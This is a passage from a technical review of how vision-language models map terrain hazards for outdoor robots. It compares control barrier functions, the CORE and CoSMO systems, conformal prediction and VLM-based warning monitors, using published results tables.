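| Full | 0.827 | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.977 |
| Key terms replaced by synonyms | 0.842 | 0.867 | 0.925 | 0.936 |
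| Generic robot description | 0.819 | 0.878 | 0.906 | 0.952 |
| No ban on directional words | 0.808 | 0.803 | 0.808 | 0.994 |
| No terrain guidelines | 0.823 | 0.802 | 0.868 | 0.927 |
| No guidelines at all | 0.820 | 0.798 | 0.815 | 0.982 |

On terrain, no version lowered the IoU by more than 0.019. Replacing words such as "risk" with synonyms such as "danger level" raised it by 0.015, so differences of this size are probably not meaningful.

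Removing all the guidelines had a larger effect on the photographs with signs, lowering the IoU from 0.904 to 0.798. There were only 12 of these photographs, so worse results on just two of them could account for the drop. Gemini apparently obeys most signs without being told to, since removing all the guidelines, including the instruction to follow signs, was hardly worse than removing only the terrain guidelines.

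Without the guidelines, precision on signs fell while recall stayed high. Miki and colleagues don't specify whether they scored the safe or the dangerous area. The extra errors are false alarms if they scored the dangerous area, but if they scored the safe area, the model labelled dangerous areas as safe, and the same drop in IoU would be much more serious.

Other models have been far less stable. Some prompts left the small models in the water study with no usable ratings, and changing one word could stop OWLS from ever reaching its goal. The tasks and the models both differ, and no study has varied one while holding the other fixed, but three differences probably matter:

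- **Precision of the answer.** ROAM's terrain test mostly requires the VLM to separate walls and trees from open ground, so many answers produce nearly the same map. The water study required one of four ratings for a surface whose depth nobody could see.
- **Age and size of the model.** Gemini 3.5 Flash is much newer than the small models in the water study, and better at following instructions.
- **Where the words go.** OWLS passes its prompt straight to a segmenter, whereas ROAM's VLM interprets the prompt first and then chooses the words for the segmenter.

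Du and colleagues described the same objects in five ways, for example by function or by the need they meet. In fog, Seg-Zero's average IoU stayed between 39.8% and 41.2% across the descriptions. At night, Seg-R1 scored 21.1% with descriptions of function but 11.7% with descriptions of need. Stable scores from one model in one condition are therefore weak evidence that scores will be stable with other models or in other conditions.

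### When the provider withdraws the model

ROAM's robot hiked with the VLM gpt-4-vision-preview. After OpenAI withdrew that model, Miki and colleagues ran their main comparison with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several open models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were then withdrawn too, so the prompt test used Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The replacement models produced good risk maps without changes to the rest of the system, which the researchers take as evidence that ROAM works with any capable VLM. But nobody repeated the hikes with them, so the finding that no intervention was due to a wrong VLM label applies only to a model that developers can no longer use. The benchmark scores are also hard to compare across generations, because those for Gemini 2.0 Flash were calculated over all pixels pooled together, while those for Gemini 3.5 Flash were averaged over images.

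A new model with a better average can still miss hazards that the old one recognised. Suppose the old model missed 20 of 1,000 test hazards and the new one misses 15. If the old model recognised ten of those 15, operators have no reason to expect those ten failures, and any rules they wrote around the old failures won't help. In the stair test, newer versions of Gemini blocked many staircases that an older one had passed. This was an improvement, but developers could only know that by rerunning the test. They would also have to recheck any confidence threshold.

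Developers can do part of this testing without a field trial, by running the new model on images recorded during earlier trials and comparing its labels with the old ones. For ROAM, the new model would also have to write its own notes for the later prompts. A replay can show that the new model misses a fence, but it can't show where the robot would have gone next, because a different label might have sent it down another path with other hazards. Some new field trials are still necessary.

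Open weights let developers download a model, keep that exact version (known as pinning) and run it on the robot, so no provider can withdraw it. If the model fails on a particular fence, they can add that fence to their tests and rerun them after every change. Pinning also preserves the model's faults. ROAM's fixed segmenter kept making the same errors at the construction sites, but developers can study such errors and check whether a replacement fixes them.

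Pinning a model has drawbacks too. The open models in ROAM's comparison were much worse at signs than the best commercial one, and open weights may not come with open training data, so developers may still be unable to tell which conditions are unfamiliar to the model. The answer also depends on more than the weights. Al Maruf and colleagues had to compress Qwen2.5-VL to 4 bits per weight and InternVL3 to 8 bits to fit their hardware, and the models divided or resized images differently. A developer who pins a model therefore also needs to fix its numerical precision, image size, prompt and segmenter, and rerun the tests if any of them changes.

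## Turning the hazard map into an enforced constraint

In OWLS and ROAM, a hazard on the map makes a route less attractive but does not rule it out. To enforce a safety constraint, software has to check every motion command just before the robot carries it out and change any command that would break the constraint.

### Control barrier functions

One common way to enforce the hazard map as a constraint is to use a control barrier function (CBF). *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the theory, which starts with a function h(x) of the robot's state x. This function is positive where the robot is safe, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. The safe set contains every state with h(x) ≥ 0. For a pond, h can be the distance in metres to the water's edge, taken as negative inside the water.

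The controller must then keep to this inequality:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which the safety margin changes. On the right, α is any strictly increasing function that equals zero at zero. The simplest choice multiplies h by a constant. With a constant of 0.25 per second, the robot may approach the water at these speeds:

| Distance to the water | Fastest permitted approach |
|---|---|
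| 4 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.50 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.25 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0.05 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s |

At these limits, the robot covers about 22% of the remaining distance every second, so it keeps getting closer to the water without reaching it. The CBF inequality applies throughout the safe set, so the robot starts to slow down early. Nagumo's older condition, from the 1940s, restricted motion only on the boundary.

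A filter enforces the inequality while changing the planner's command, u_nom, as little as possible:

minimise |u − u_nom|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

Suppose the robot is 1 m from a straight shoreline, and the planner commands 0.5 m/s towards the water and 0.3 m/s along the shore. The filter cuts the speed towards the water to 0.25 m/s and leaves the speed along the shore unchanged. At any distance above 2 m, it would not change this command.

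Ames and colleagues show that a robot which starts in the safe set and always satisfies the inequality stays there. If noise or a modelling error pushes it out, satisfying the inequality brings it back. When the robot is 0.4 m into the water, h is −0.4, so it must head for the shore at 0.1 m/s or faster. The proof assumes the robot moves as its model predicts, which may not hold if it slides on wet grass.

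The proof also takes h as given, but software computes h from the map. If the segmenter misses the pond, h becomes the distance to the nearest hazard it did mark. If that hazard is a wall 20 m away, the filter would allow 5 m/s, and the robot could drive into the water without ever breaking the inequality. The guarantee therefore applies only to the map's safe set, and no controller can make up for a pond that the map shows as safe.

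### How CORE builds its barrier

CORE, a system that Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) describe in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, connects a VLM to a CBF. The VLM writes its safety rules as predicates, each of which combines a class of object or surface with one of four spatial operators:

| Predicate | Meaning | Pixels it selects |
|---|---|---|
| ON(sidewalk) | A surface intended for travel | The sidewalk |
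| NEAR(desk) | A solid object the robot could hit | The desk |
| AROUND(sign) | The area near the object is dangerous | The sign and a border around it |
| BETWEEN(cone) | A row of objects closes off an area | Everything inside an outline stretched around the cones |

CORE turns an image into a constraint in five steps:

1. A VLM, Gemma 3 27B in compressed form, receives the image and a prompt that explains when each operator applies. It writes a short justification, then lists the safe and unsafe regions.
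2. SAM 3 finds the pixels of each class, and the software applies the operators. Where a safe and an unsafe region overlap, unsafe wins.
3. The software uses depth data to place the pixels on a grid of 20 cm cells, and counts the safe and unsafe points in each cell.
4. A cell counts as safe if at least half of its points are safe.
5. The software sets h to the distance from the edge of the safe area, negative outside it, and runs a CBF filter with the constant of 0.25 used above.

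AROUND widens an object's outline with a 50-pixel kernel, which adds a border of about 25 pixels on each side. Because the border is set in pixels, its width on the ground depends on how far away the object is. On the physical robot's camera, it is roughly 27 cm for a sign 6 m away but 14 cm at 3 m, so the border in each new image covers less ground as the robot approaches. Pixels beside the top of a sign also show whatever is behind it, so some of the forbidden cells may lie well beyond the sign.

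In the voting step, a cell with 10 safe points and 6 unsafe ones has a safe share of 10/16 = 0.625, which passes the threshold of 0.5, so the robot may enter. Ravichandran and colleagues write this share as the probability that the cell is safe, but it is a share of votes and doesn't mean that the robot has a 62.5% chance of being safe. All 16 points may come from one image and share one segmentation error, in which case they are not independent evidence. Or the segmentation may be perfect and the edge of the hazard may run through the cell, so that 6 of the 16 points really are dangerous.

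Even if the share were a calibrated probability, 0.5 would be a very low threshold. By the earlier calculation, the threshold should be 0.999 when a hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a detour.

Early mistakes can also persist because the counts accumulate. If a cell has collected 100 safe points before the sign first appears in the VLM's output, it needs more than 100 unsafe points to close. But accumulation also protects the map from a single bad frame, so removing it would cause more false alarms.

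### What CORE achieved

Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In six tasks, the planner led the robot towards something it should avoid, such as a row of cones, a forklift, a wet-floor sign or a lawn. In the other six, the planned route was safe and the filter should not have interfered. Each task ran five times. The table converts the published percentages into runs:

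| Method | Safe tasks completed (of 30) | Unsafe tasks prevented (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| CORE with the correct rules supplied in advance | 30 | 29 |
| CORE | 29 | 28 |
| Rules that a language model wrote before the run | 28 | 5 |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 30 | 0 |

CORE succeeded in 57 of 60 runs (95%). In two of the three failures, the VLM did not give the right rule in time. One of these was in the hospital, where the VLM listed a bin and a table but left out a wet-floor sign in plain view. The third was a grounding error, the kind in which noise in the depth data creates "ghost" obstacles that block a safe route.

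On a legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot in an indoor lab, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 runs (86.6%), with two failures among the 15 safe runs and two among the 15 unsafe ones. One failure occurred because the VLM's rule was too strict. The other three were grounding errors, in which the system put a constraint in the wrong place or misidentified an object. The CBF caused no failures in either setting. Grounding errors also caused most of the interventions on ROAM's hikes.

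The researchers also tested the VLM step on its own, using 100 images from their experiments:

| VLM | Correct safe regions | Correct unsafe regions | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 91% | 85% | 4.1 s |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 67% | 2.2 s |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 77% | 73% | 26.6 s |
| Llava 34B | 49% | 56% | 6.0 s |

A fifth model, Llava 13B, never produced an answer in the required format. Asking Gemma 3 27B to skip the written justification cut its time to 2.8 s, but accuracy fell to 61% on safe regions and 77% on unsafe ones.

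CORE prevented 93% of the unsafe tasks, although the VLM got only 85% of unsafe regions right. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts whole runs and the second counts answers about single images. The first is probably higher because the robot sees each hazard several times.

### What the 90% certificate assumes

Repeated looks are also the basis of CORE's guarantee, Theorem 1. It needs three things:

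- **A detection function**, which gives a lower bound on the chance that one look reveals an unsafe region at a given distance.
- **A reserve for the worst cases**, meaning a share γ of settings in which the VLM may fail however often it looks.
- **An initial safe radius** around the robot with no unsafe region in it.

If the robot then moves slowly enough to collect the looks it needs, the theorem limits the chance that it ever enters an unsafe region to δ, which includes the reserve γ. The researchers found a certificate for δ = 0.1, so at least 90% of trajectories stay safe.

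A limit of 10% per trajectory would be too high for a robot that walks beside a lake every day, because the certificate would still hold if the robot entered the water on one trip in ten. The same limit may be acceptable for a robot that brushes past office furniture.

The calculation behind the certificate is also less cautious than the main text suggests. In the main text, a third of the permitted risk is reserved for the worst cases, but the appendix sets this reserve to zero, which Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge is not conservative. They lower the detection rate from the measured 85% to 75% to allow for sampling error. They note that if the VLM instead failed every time in 25% of settings and worked perfectly in the rest, the certificate would fall to 75%.

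Whether the VLM misses a hazard occasionally or every time matters more than its detection rate. Suppose it detects 85% of hazards per look on average. In the second column below, every look is independent. In the third, the VLM can never recognise 5% of hazards, but detects the others often enough to keep the average at 85%.

| Looks | Missed if looks are independent | Missed if 5% are never recognisable |
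|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 0.34% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 5.01% |

After four looks, the second case is about 100 times worse than the first, but a test on single images would give 85% in both. The test on 100 images therefore can't show which case applies. To find out, developers would have to show the VLM the same hazard repeatedly and check whether it fails every time.

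CORE's VLM missed the wet-floor sign in one run but found it in the other four, so that error was not permanent. ROAM's segmenter, however, kept making the same errors at the two construction sites. Designers of outdoor robots should probably expect both kinds of error, so they need a reserve greater than zero and a reason for choosing its size.

The simulated result of 28 in 30 is compatible with a 90% guarantee, but too few runs to establish one.

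### Delay as distance

Theorem 1 links safety to speed because the robot keeps moving while the VLM processes an image, covering a distance equal to its speed times the delay. The last column shows a worse case, in which a hazard comes into view just after the robot has sent an image to the VLM. The robot sends the next image 4.1 s later, and the VLM takes another 4.1 s to answer.

| Robot's speed | Distance during one answer (4.1 s) | Distance in the worse case (8.2 s) |
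|---|---|---|
| 0.35 m/s | 1.4 m | 2.9 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 2.1 m | 4.1 m |
| 1 m/s | 4.1 m | 8.2 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 6.2 m | 12.3 m |

CORE's certificate uses a safe radius of 4 m. A robot walking at an ordinary pace of 1 m/s crosses this radius before a single answer arrives. It would have to move at under 0.5 m/s to stay within the radius even in the worse case.

The certificate assumes a speed of 0.35 m/s and a delay of about 3 s, which allows three looks while the robot travels 4 m. But in the full system, the VLM took 4.37 s on average, and placing its rules on the map took another 0.75 s. Even ignoring the extra 0.75 s, the robot can complete only two looks in 4 m. If each look detects 75% of hazards and misses are independent, the share of hazards missed by every look rises from 1.6% to 6.3%.

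CORE has even less time to map a hazard because it uses only depth measurements between 3 m and 7 m. It discards closer ones because nearby objects block the camera's view and make wrong rules more likely, and farther ones because they are too inaccurate. When the robot drives at 1 m/s, a hazard passes through this 4 m band in 4 s, which can fall between two images. The robot would then never map the hazard, unless the VLM had already named the same kind of object.

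A late answer also undermines the CBF's safety guarantee, because CORE's proof assumes that a map update never turns the robot's current position from safe to unsafe. If the rule "AROUND(sign)" arrives when the robot is already beside the sign, the filter can only steer it back out of the unsafe area, which may be good enough on a wet floor but not on thin ice.

### Conformal prediction

CORE's threshold of 0.5 does not correspond to a particular error rate. Conformal prediction uses held-out labelled examples to choose a threshold that guarantees how often the true label will be among those the system keeps, provided new cases resemble the examples.

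Suppose developers have 19 labelled patches of ground and want to keep the true label 90% of the time:

1. For each patch, they measure how badly the true label fits, for example by the distance between the image vector and the text vector. This is the nonconformity score.
2. They sort the scores and take the 18th smallest as the threshold, because 90% of 19 + 1 is 18. Say it is 0.26.
3. For a new patch, the software keeps every label with a score of 0.26 or less. If grass scores 0.21, water 0.25 and gravel 0.31, the set is {grass, water}.
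4. The planner uses the most cautious label in the set, so it treats the patch as water.

If the new patch comes from the same source as the 19 others, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th. It therefore has a 90% chance of ranking in the first 18. This guarantee holds however poor the VLM's confidence scores are, but a poor VLM produces larger sets, so the robot treats more of the grass as possible water.

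*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to whole maps. It scores each calibration environment by the worst labelling error in any cell, at any time, along any of the sampled paths, so one threshold covers an entire mission.

Their guarantee assumes that a cell within range is free space if the sensor gets no reading from it. Lidar often gets no reliable reading from water, as Malone and colleagues found at flooded roads. The software would then class a pond as free ground, and the guarantee would not apply.

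### CoSMO

Sundarsingh and colleagues' method also needs a fixed list of labels, because its scores depend on probabilities that change whenever the list grows. *CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction for a robot that searches homes for objects while keeping a suitable distance from each kind of obstacle.

CoSMO uses the raw distance between a cell's image vector and a label's text vector, so a new label does not alter any earlier score. As the list grew from one label to four, CoSMO's coverage stayed at about 90%, while the coverage of an older method that uses probability-based scores fell from 100% to 0%. Munim and colleagues found the same problem when they extended a segmenter's list of names.

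CoSMO also keeps adjusting its threshold. A stronger model or a person, which the researchers call the expert, supplies the correct labels after a delay. The software then checks whether the true label of every cell within 0.6 m of the robot was in its set, and updates a risk setting:

new setting = old setting + 0.05 × (0.1 − error)

The error is 1 if any cell's label was missing and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the setting by 0.045, which loosens the threshold and enlarges the sets. A success raises it by 0.005. Nine successes offset one miss, so the error rate settles at 10%. If the setting starts at 0.1, the average error over 1,000 steps must be within 1.9 percentage points of 10%, whatever the robot encounters.

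This result is strong for the average error rate but weak for any particular moment. A robot could satisfy it by being right for nine minutes on an open lawn and wrong for one minute beside a lake. The expert's labels also arrive late, so they describe past conditions. Wang and colleagues show that the error rate at the time of planning can exceed the target by the delay multiplied by how fast conditions change, plus a term for dependence between steps. If conditions shifted the error rate by 0.5 percentage points per step and the labels arrived 20 steps late, the 10% limit would become 20% even without the second term.

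The researchers ran 2,195 simulated episodes in scanned homes. An episode failed as soon as the robot came too close to an obstacle for its type:

| Method | Reached all targets | Came too close |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry only | 11.3% | 25.5% |
| VLM's best label | 18.4% | 13.1% |
| Largest clearance around everything | 8.7% | 8.9% |
| CoSMO, perfect expert | 13.8% | 9.8% |
| CoSMO, detector as expert | 16.5% | 10.5% |

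CoSMO cut violations by 61.6% compared with using geometry alone. Using the VLM's best label achieved about four fifths of that reduction, with a higher success rate. Calibration improved safety by a further 3.3 percentage points, but fewer robots reached their targets, partly because wider clearances closed off doorways and corridors.

It is also doubtful how much of the extra safety comes from the guarantee. In a smaller test of 330 episodes, the researchers varied the target rate for keeping the true label. The violation rate was 9.1% at a 20% target and 8.2% at an 80% target, and higher than both at the targets in between. If better coverage kept the robot safe, raising the target from 20% to 80% should have reduced violations much more.

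On a legged Unitree Go2 robot in two indoor scenes, the VLM's best label was right 58.1% of the time, while CoSMO's label sets contained the true label 90.7% of the time, against a target of 90%. The robot still came too close to an obstacle in 5 of 30 trials and reached its goal in 14. A trial can be unsafe even when the coverage target is met, because it has many steps and one violation ends it.

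Two design choices limit CoSMO's use on natural terrain. First, it adds clearance only around cells that the depth data shows as obstacles, and its guarantee assumes that this detection is reliable. A flat pond would get no clearance even if "water" was in its label set. Second, a cell whose set is empty gets no extra clearance, although a robot should be cautious around unfamiliar things. Wang and colleagues show that using the largest clearance for empty sets would extend the guarantee to those cells, but in their tests it did not consistently reduce violations.

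### Correlated frames and new sites

Conformal prediction relies on its examples being interchangeable, but frames from a robot's video are not. Thirty frames of the same puddle provide little more information than one, and each move the robot makes determines what it sees next.

*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) measured the effect on software agents that follow written directions through scanned buildings. At each step, the agent chooses its next position from a short list, and the conformal set should contain the correct choice. The researchers first calibrated in the usual way, treating each step of each route as a separate example. On the main dataset, the sets contained the correct choice at only 85.0% to 89.2% of steps when the target was 90%, and at 60.8% to 65.3% when the target was 70%.

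Their alternative, ENCP, uses only the score at each route's worst step. A threshold that covers this step covers all the others, so the 90% guarantee applies to the whole route, however its steps depend on each other. However, the average set grew from 2.4–3.2 choices to 3.6–6.7, because one difficult step can determine the score of a long route.

ENCP accounts for the dependence between steps but not for the move to a new place. When calibration and test routes came from the same pool of buildings, the share of fully covered routes was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. When the test routes came from buildings the agents had never seen, only one of six combinations of agent and dataset reached its target. The share of individual steps covered still stayed above target, probably because the larger sets left some margin.

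The first comparison, with pooled steps, also used unseen buildings for the test. Its shortfall therefore has two causes, and the study doesn't show how much comes from correlated steps alone.

For an outdoor robot, the number of sites therefore matters more than the number of images. Ten thousand frames from ten trails are closer to ten independent examples than to ten thousand. With ten examples, conformal prediction can guarantee at most about 91% coverage. Any stricter guarantee makes the threshold infinite, so no patch of ground can be ruled out as water. A guarantee calibrated on summer trails also would not necessarily hold on a snowy one.

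### Rules from the user

CORE's VLM has to notice that a rule applies before the system can enforce it. A person who knows the site can state the rule instead. In *From Words to Safety* (2025), Feng, Zhang and Bansal convert such instructions into constraints:

1. GPT-4o translates a sentence such as "keep 0.25 m away from cars" into a template with the type of rule, the object, a distance and speed limits.
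2. Two segmenters locate the object. One understands free text but draws rough outlines, and the other draws good outlines without knowing the names. The software keeps the regions on which they agree.
3. Depth data places the object on a persistent map.
4. A filter simulates many possible motions over the next moments and measures the smallest safety margin along each. If the planner's command leaves enough margin, it goes ahead. Otherwise the robot follows the safest motion found.

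Unlike a CBF, the filter can handle speed limits and distances together without anyone designing a new function h, but it checks only a sample of motions over a short period. Feng and colleagues therefore do not formally claim that the robot stays safe indefinitely, and rely instead on its ability to stop within a few steps.

They tested six types of rule in simulation, with perfect sensors and five runs per rule:

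| Type of rule | Example | Rule kept | Rule kept by obstacle avoidance alone | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden area | Avoid the swimming pool | 100% | 25% | 10% |
| Spatial relation | Don't go beneath the table | 100% | 80% | 8% |
| Distance | Stay 0.25 m from cars | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Speed | Move slowly on the carpet | 93% | 17% | 3% |
| Combination | Avoid the table and move slowly on the carpet | 93% | 33% | 20% |
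| Vague intent | Be extra careful near stairs | 100% | 0% | 40% |

Most failures were false alarms, in which an outline was too large or the filter kept overriding the planner until time ran out. In the translation step, GPT-4o produced the correct template in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. The paper describes real-robot tests of only one rule in one office, so it gives little evidence that grounding works with noisy sensors.

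Such rules are likely to help when their author knows what is on the site. CORE prevented 29 of 30 unsafe tasks with correct rules supplied in advance, but only 5 with rules that a language model wrote, also in advance, without seeing the site. A farmer can name the pond and the slurry pit, but nobody can list everything on a 10 km trail. Even a correct rule about the pond works only if the segmenter finds the pond.

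*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) explores a different approach: a single trained filter that takes the rule as text and predicts directly from learned image and language features whether an action would break it. Such a filter could accept a new rule without redesign or retraining, but how well it works on rules outside its training is an open question that the paper sets out to study.

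### Letting the VLM adjust only the caution

In all the systems above, a mistake by the model can leave the robot free to enter a hazard. AlphaAdj, the system in *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026), gives the VLM a much smaller role. Geometry alone determines where the obstacles are. The VLM only scores, from 0 to 1, how strongly the robot should yield to what it sees, and the software uses this score to set the constant in the CBF.

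A second calculation caps that constant according to the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle. The VLM can only lower the constant from this cap, to a minimum of 0.10, which makes the robot more cautious. If the VLM wrongly scores a person as harmless, the robot behaves as it would without a VLM.

AlphaAdj is also fast, taking 0.158 s on average, because it reads the score from the probabilities of the first digit instead of waiting for a full answer. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels 16 cm in that time, compared with 4.1 m in the time CORE takes. The controller runs 60 times a second without waiting for the VLM and ignores any score older than 1.8 s.

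In simulation, Chen and Chandra placed either a person or a harmless object at the same spot. With the VLM, the robot left 1.55 m of clearance around the person and 1.14 m around the object, while a geometry-only version left 0.96 m around both. When a person crossed the robot's path at 0.7 to 0.85 m/s, the extra clearance helped the robot with the VLM avoid every collision, whereas the geometry-only version collided.

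The scores are crude. A cardboard box received 0.36, a person 0.51 and an empty hospital bed 0.55, so the robot would yield more to the bed than to the person. Because of the cap, this reduces efficiency somewhat but does not make the robot less safe than it would be with geometry alone.

The cap also has a price on natural terrain. The constant in a CBF controls how fast the robot may approach a boundary, and if the geometric map contains no boundary around the pond, there is nothing to approach slowly. The table compares the four main systems on this point:

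| System | What the models control | Can they close off a flat pond that the geometric map shows as free? |
|---|---|---|
| CORE | Which areas are forbidden | Yes, if the VLM names it and the segmenter finds it |
| From Words to Safety | Where the user's forbidden object is | Yes, if the user mentions it and the segmenters find it |
| CoSMO | How much clearance each detected obstacle gets | No |
| AlphaAdj | How quickly the robot may approach a detected obstacle | No |

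The two systems that could keep the robot out of the pond work only if the model is right. AlphaAdj can tolerate a wrong answer from its VLM because geometry has already set the boundaries, but for the same reason it can't protect the robot from hazards that geometry misses.

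## Independent checks and fallbacks

AlphaAdj's VLM can only make the robot more cautious. Designers can apply the same rule by letting a VLM add hazards to the lidar map but not remove them. As with the construction system's two corrections, wrongly removing a hazard can be a false-safe error, whereas wrongly adding one causes only a false alarm.

### Adding hazards and clearing ground

The two rules lead to different results in tall grass but to the same results at a flat pond:

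| Ground | Lidar map | VLM's label | VLM may only add hazards | VLM may also clear ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tall grass on firm soil | Blocked | "Grass" | Stays blocked (false alarm) | Opens, and the robot crosses |
| Tall grass hiding a boulder | Blocked | "Grass" | Stays blocked, correctly | Opens (false-safe) |
| Flat pond | Free | "Water" | Closes, correctly | Closes, correctly |
| Flat pond | Free | "Grass" | Stays free (false-safe) | Stays free (false-safe) |

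In the last row, the robot may enter the pond under either rule, but it could also have done so without a VLM. The drawback of the stricter rule is that even a perfect VLM can't get the robot across a meadow (first row).

The experiments in *PIVOT* show how high this cost can be. A wheeled robot plans by geometry alone until it finds no path. GPT-5 then rates the blocked patch, and the software lowers the patch's cost if the rating is good. The table gives the share of a 1,277 m route that the robot drove without help, averaged over five runs:

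| Segment | Geometry only | With GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tall grass | 12.3% | 100% |
| Woods | 22.7% | 92.6% |
| Around a building | 85.2% | 96.3% |
| Parking lot | 100% | 100% |
| Whole route | 59.6% | 97.0% |

With geometry alone, a person took over 11 times, and eight of those stops were unnecessary. With GPT-5, a person took over three times, at a closed gate, a fallen branch and a mannequin, and all three stops were justified. A run took 65 minutes instead of 45.

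These results strongly support letting a VLM classify tall grass as passable, but they are weak evidence that doing so is safe. The robot met only three real hazards. It also used a teach-and-repeat system, in which a person normally drives the route first, so the grass was unlikely to hide a ditch. GPT-5 received only lidar data, so anything the grass hid from the laser was missing from both its images and the geometric map. The software queries GPT-5 only when the geometric map shows no path, so a flat pond would never trigger a query.

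The label "vegetation" is not enough to justify marking a patch as safe to cross either. In one scene from *STONE Dataset* (2026), a collection of off-road recordings labelled for traversability, the label covers both low plants that a robot can cross and a roadside bush that it can't. A designer could let the VLM mark ground as safe only where some laser pulses reach the soil between the stalks, since a boulder would block them, and only when the robot is moving slowly.

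### A barrier based on clearance

Kulkarni, Katragadda and colleagues (2026), in *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture*, give the VLM no say over what counts as an obstacle. It proposes short moves, such as a 15° turn or 50 cm forward, and geometry decides whether the robot can make them safely:

1. Software turns the move into a goal point. If the point is less than 30 cm from an obstacle, the software picks another one nearby.
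2. A planner simulates 200 possible motions in each of ten rounds, looking 2.5 seconds ahead.
3. It picks the best motion that keeps at least 95% of the robot's clearance from each 0.05-second step to the next, and carries out the first step.
4. If no motion passes, the robot stops.

This is a step-by-step version of a control barrier function. A robot 1 m from a wall may approach it at up to 1 m/s, and at 20 cm the limit is 0.2 m/s, regardless of the VLM's confidence.

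| Robot and test | Trials per setting | Collisions without the barrier | Collisions with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, fixed obstacle | 20 | 80% | 0% |
| Humanoid, obstacle that appears suddenly | 20 | 100% | 0% |
| Humanoid, cluttered 6 m course | 75 | 33% to 50% | 0% |
| Humanoid, 12 m course | 60 | 100% | 0% |
| Four-legged robot, simple tasks | Not given | 67% | 20% |
| Four-legged robot, complex tasks | Not given | 91% | 8% |

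The first two rows are better evidence that the barrier works, because only the barrier differs in them. The 12 m result is the least informative, despite looking the most dramatic, because all obstacle avoidance was switched off for the comparison.

The humanoid could avoid collisions and still fail to complete the task. In the fixed-obstacle test, it reached its target in 40% of runs with the barrier. When Claude proposed the moves, the robot had no collisions but never reached the target. Kulkarni and colleagues note that the barrier can't correct a wrong goal.

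The four-legged robot's remaining collisions mostly involved thin wires, narrow poles, table edges and objects in the blind spots of an older lidar. As with any control barrier function, the safety proof doesn't cover hazards missing from the map.

Outdoor hazards that a geometric check can miss include ponds, wet mud, soft ground and places that are merely forbidden, such as a private pasture. *MOSU* (2025) adds that planning by geometry often fails where a pavement and the ground beside it are at a similar height. Feng and colleagues therefore assign obstacle boundaries to one map layer, slope and support to another, and risks from material or context to a semantic layer. A geometric check can catch a VLM's mistake about a rock, but it can't verify the VLM's judgements about hazards in the semantic layer.

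### Using a VLM as a warning system

A runtime monitor is software that watches the robot and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a zero-shot VLM can do this job. The test used 25 recordings (34,912 frames) from two indoor robots and one that drove through outdoor crowds. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters classified each moment as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Their input was 2 to 32 recent images, with or without the robot's speed and lidar distances.

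The best accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 71.6% for calling every frame safe. No model in any setting recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 of 1,419.

The labels depend on distances that the prompt did not mention, so this result is less serious than it sounds. In one dataset, for example, a frame was labelled "unsafe" if a person was within 0.6 m. A model that called such a frame "potentially unsafe" would be marked wrong, even though it would still have warned the robot.

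The researchers therefore also checked whether a "potentially unsafe" answer came before each of 86 unsafe events. A warning counted as usable if it left time to react and brake, with a margin, and came at most five seconds earlier than necessary:

| Model and input | Usable | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 images | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 images | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
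| Qwen2.5-VL, 6 images plus speed and lidar | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 images plus speed and lidar | 14 | 42 | 10 | 20 |

InternVL with six images missed only two events, but false warnings matter just as much, because a monitor that warned constantly would miss none. A rough calculation from the published scores for Qwen2.5-VL with 32 images plus speed and lidar shows that about half of its warnings fell on frames with a different label. These included at least 2,900 of the 24,996 safe frames, so a robot that stopped at each warning would stop very often.

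Confidence scores would not reliably filter these warnings. Qwen2.5-VL tended to be more confident when it was right. But InternVL, given 26 or more images and no other data, was more confident when it was wrong, with a correlation of about −0.5 between confidence and correctness.

All the labelled dangers were people or objects that came too close. Lidar measures distance directly, so a simple distance alarm would probably detect them better than all three VLMs. A VLM monitor would be more useful for water or mud, which the study did not test. Larger, newer models may do better than the three tested.

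### Would a second VLM notice the mistake?

A second VLM helps only if it correctly interprets some of the images that the first gets wrong. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the errors of pairs of leading VLMs. Both models failed on 32% to 37% of the questions that at least one got wrong. When both failed, they made the same type of error in up to 71% to 76% of cases.

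Suppose two VLMs each miss 50 of 1,000 hazards, and 35% of the hazards missed by at least one are missed by both. They then share about 26 misses, so adding the second VLM only cuts the number of missed hazards by about half. If their failures were independent, they would share only two or three misses.

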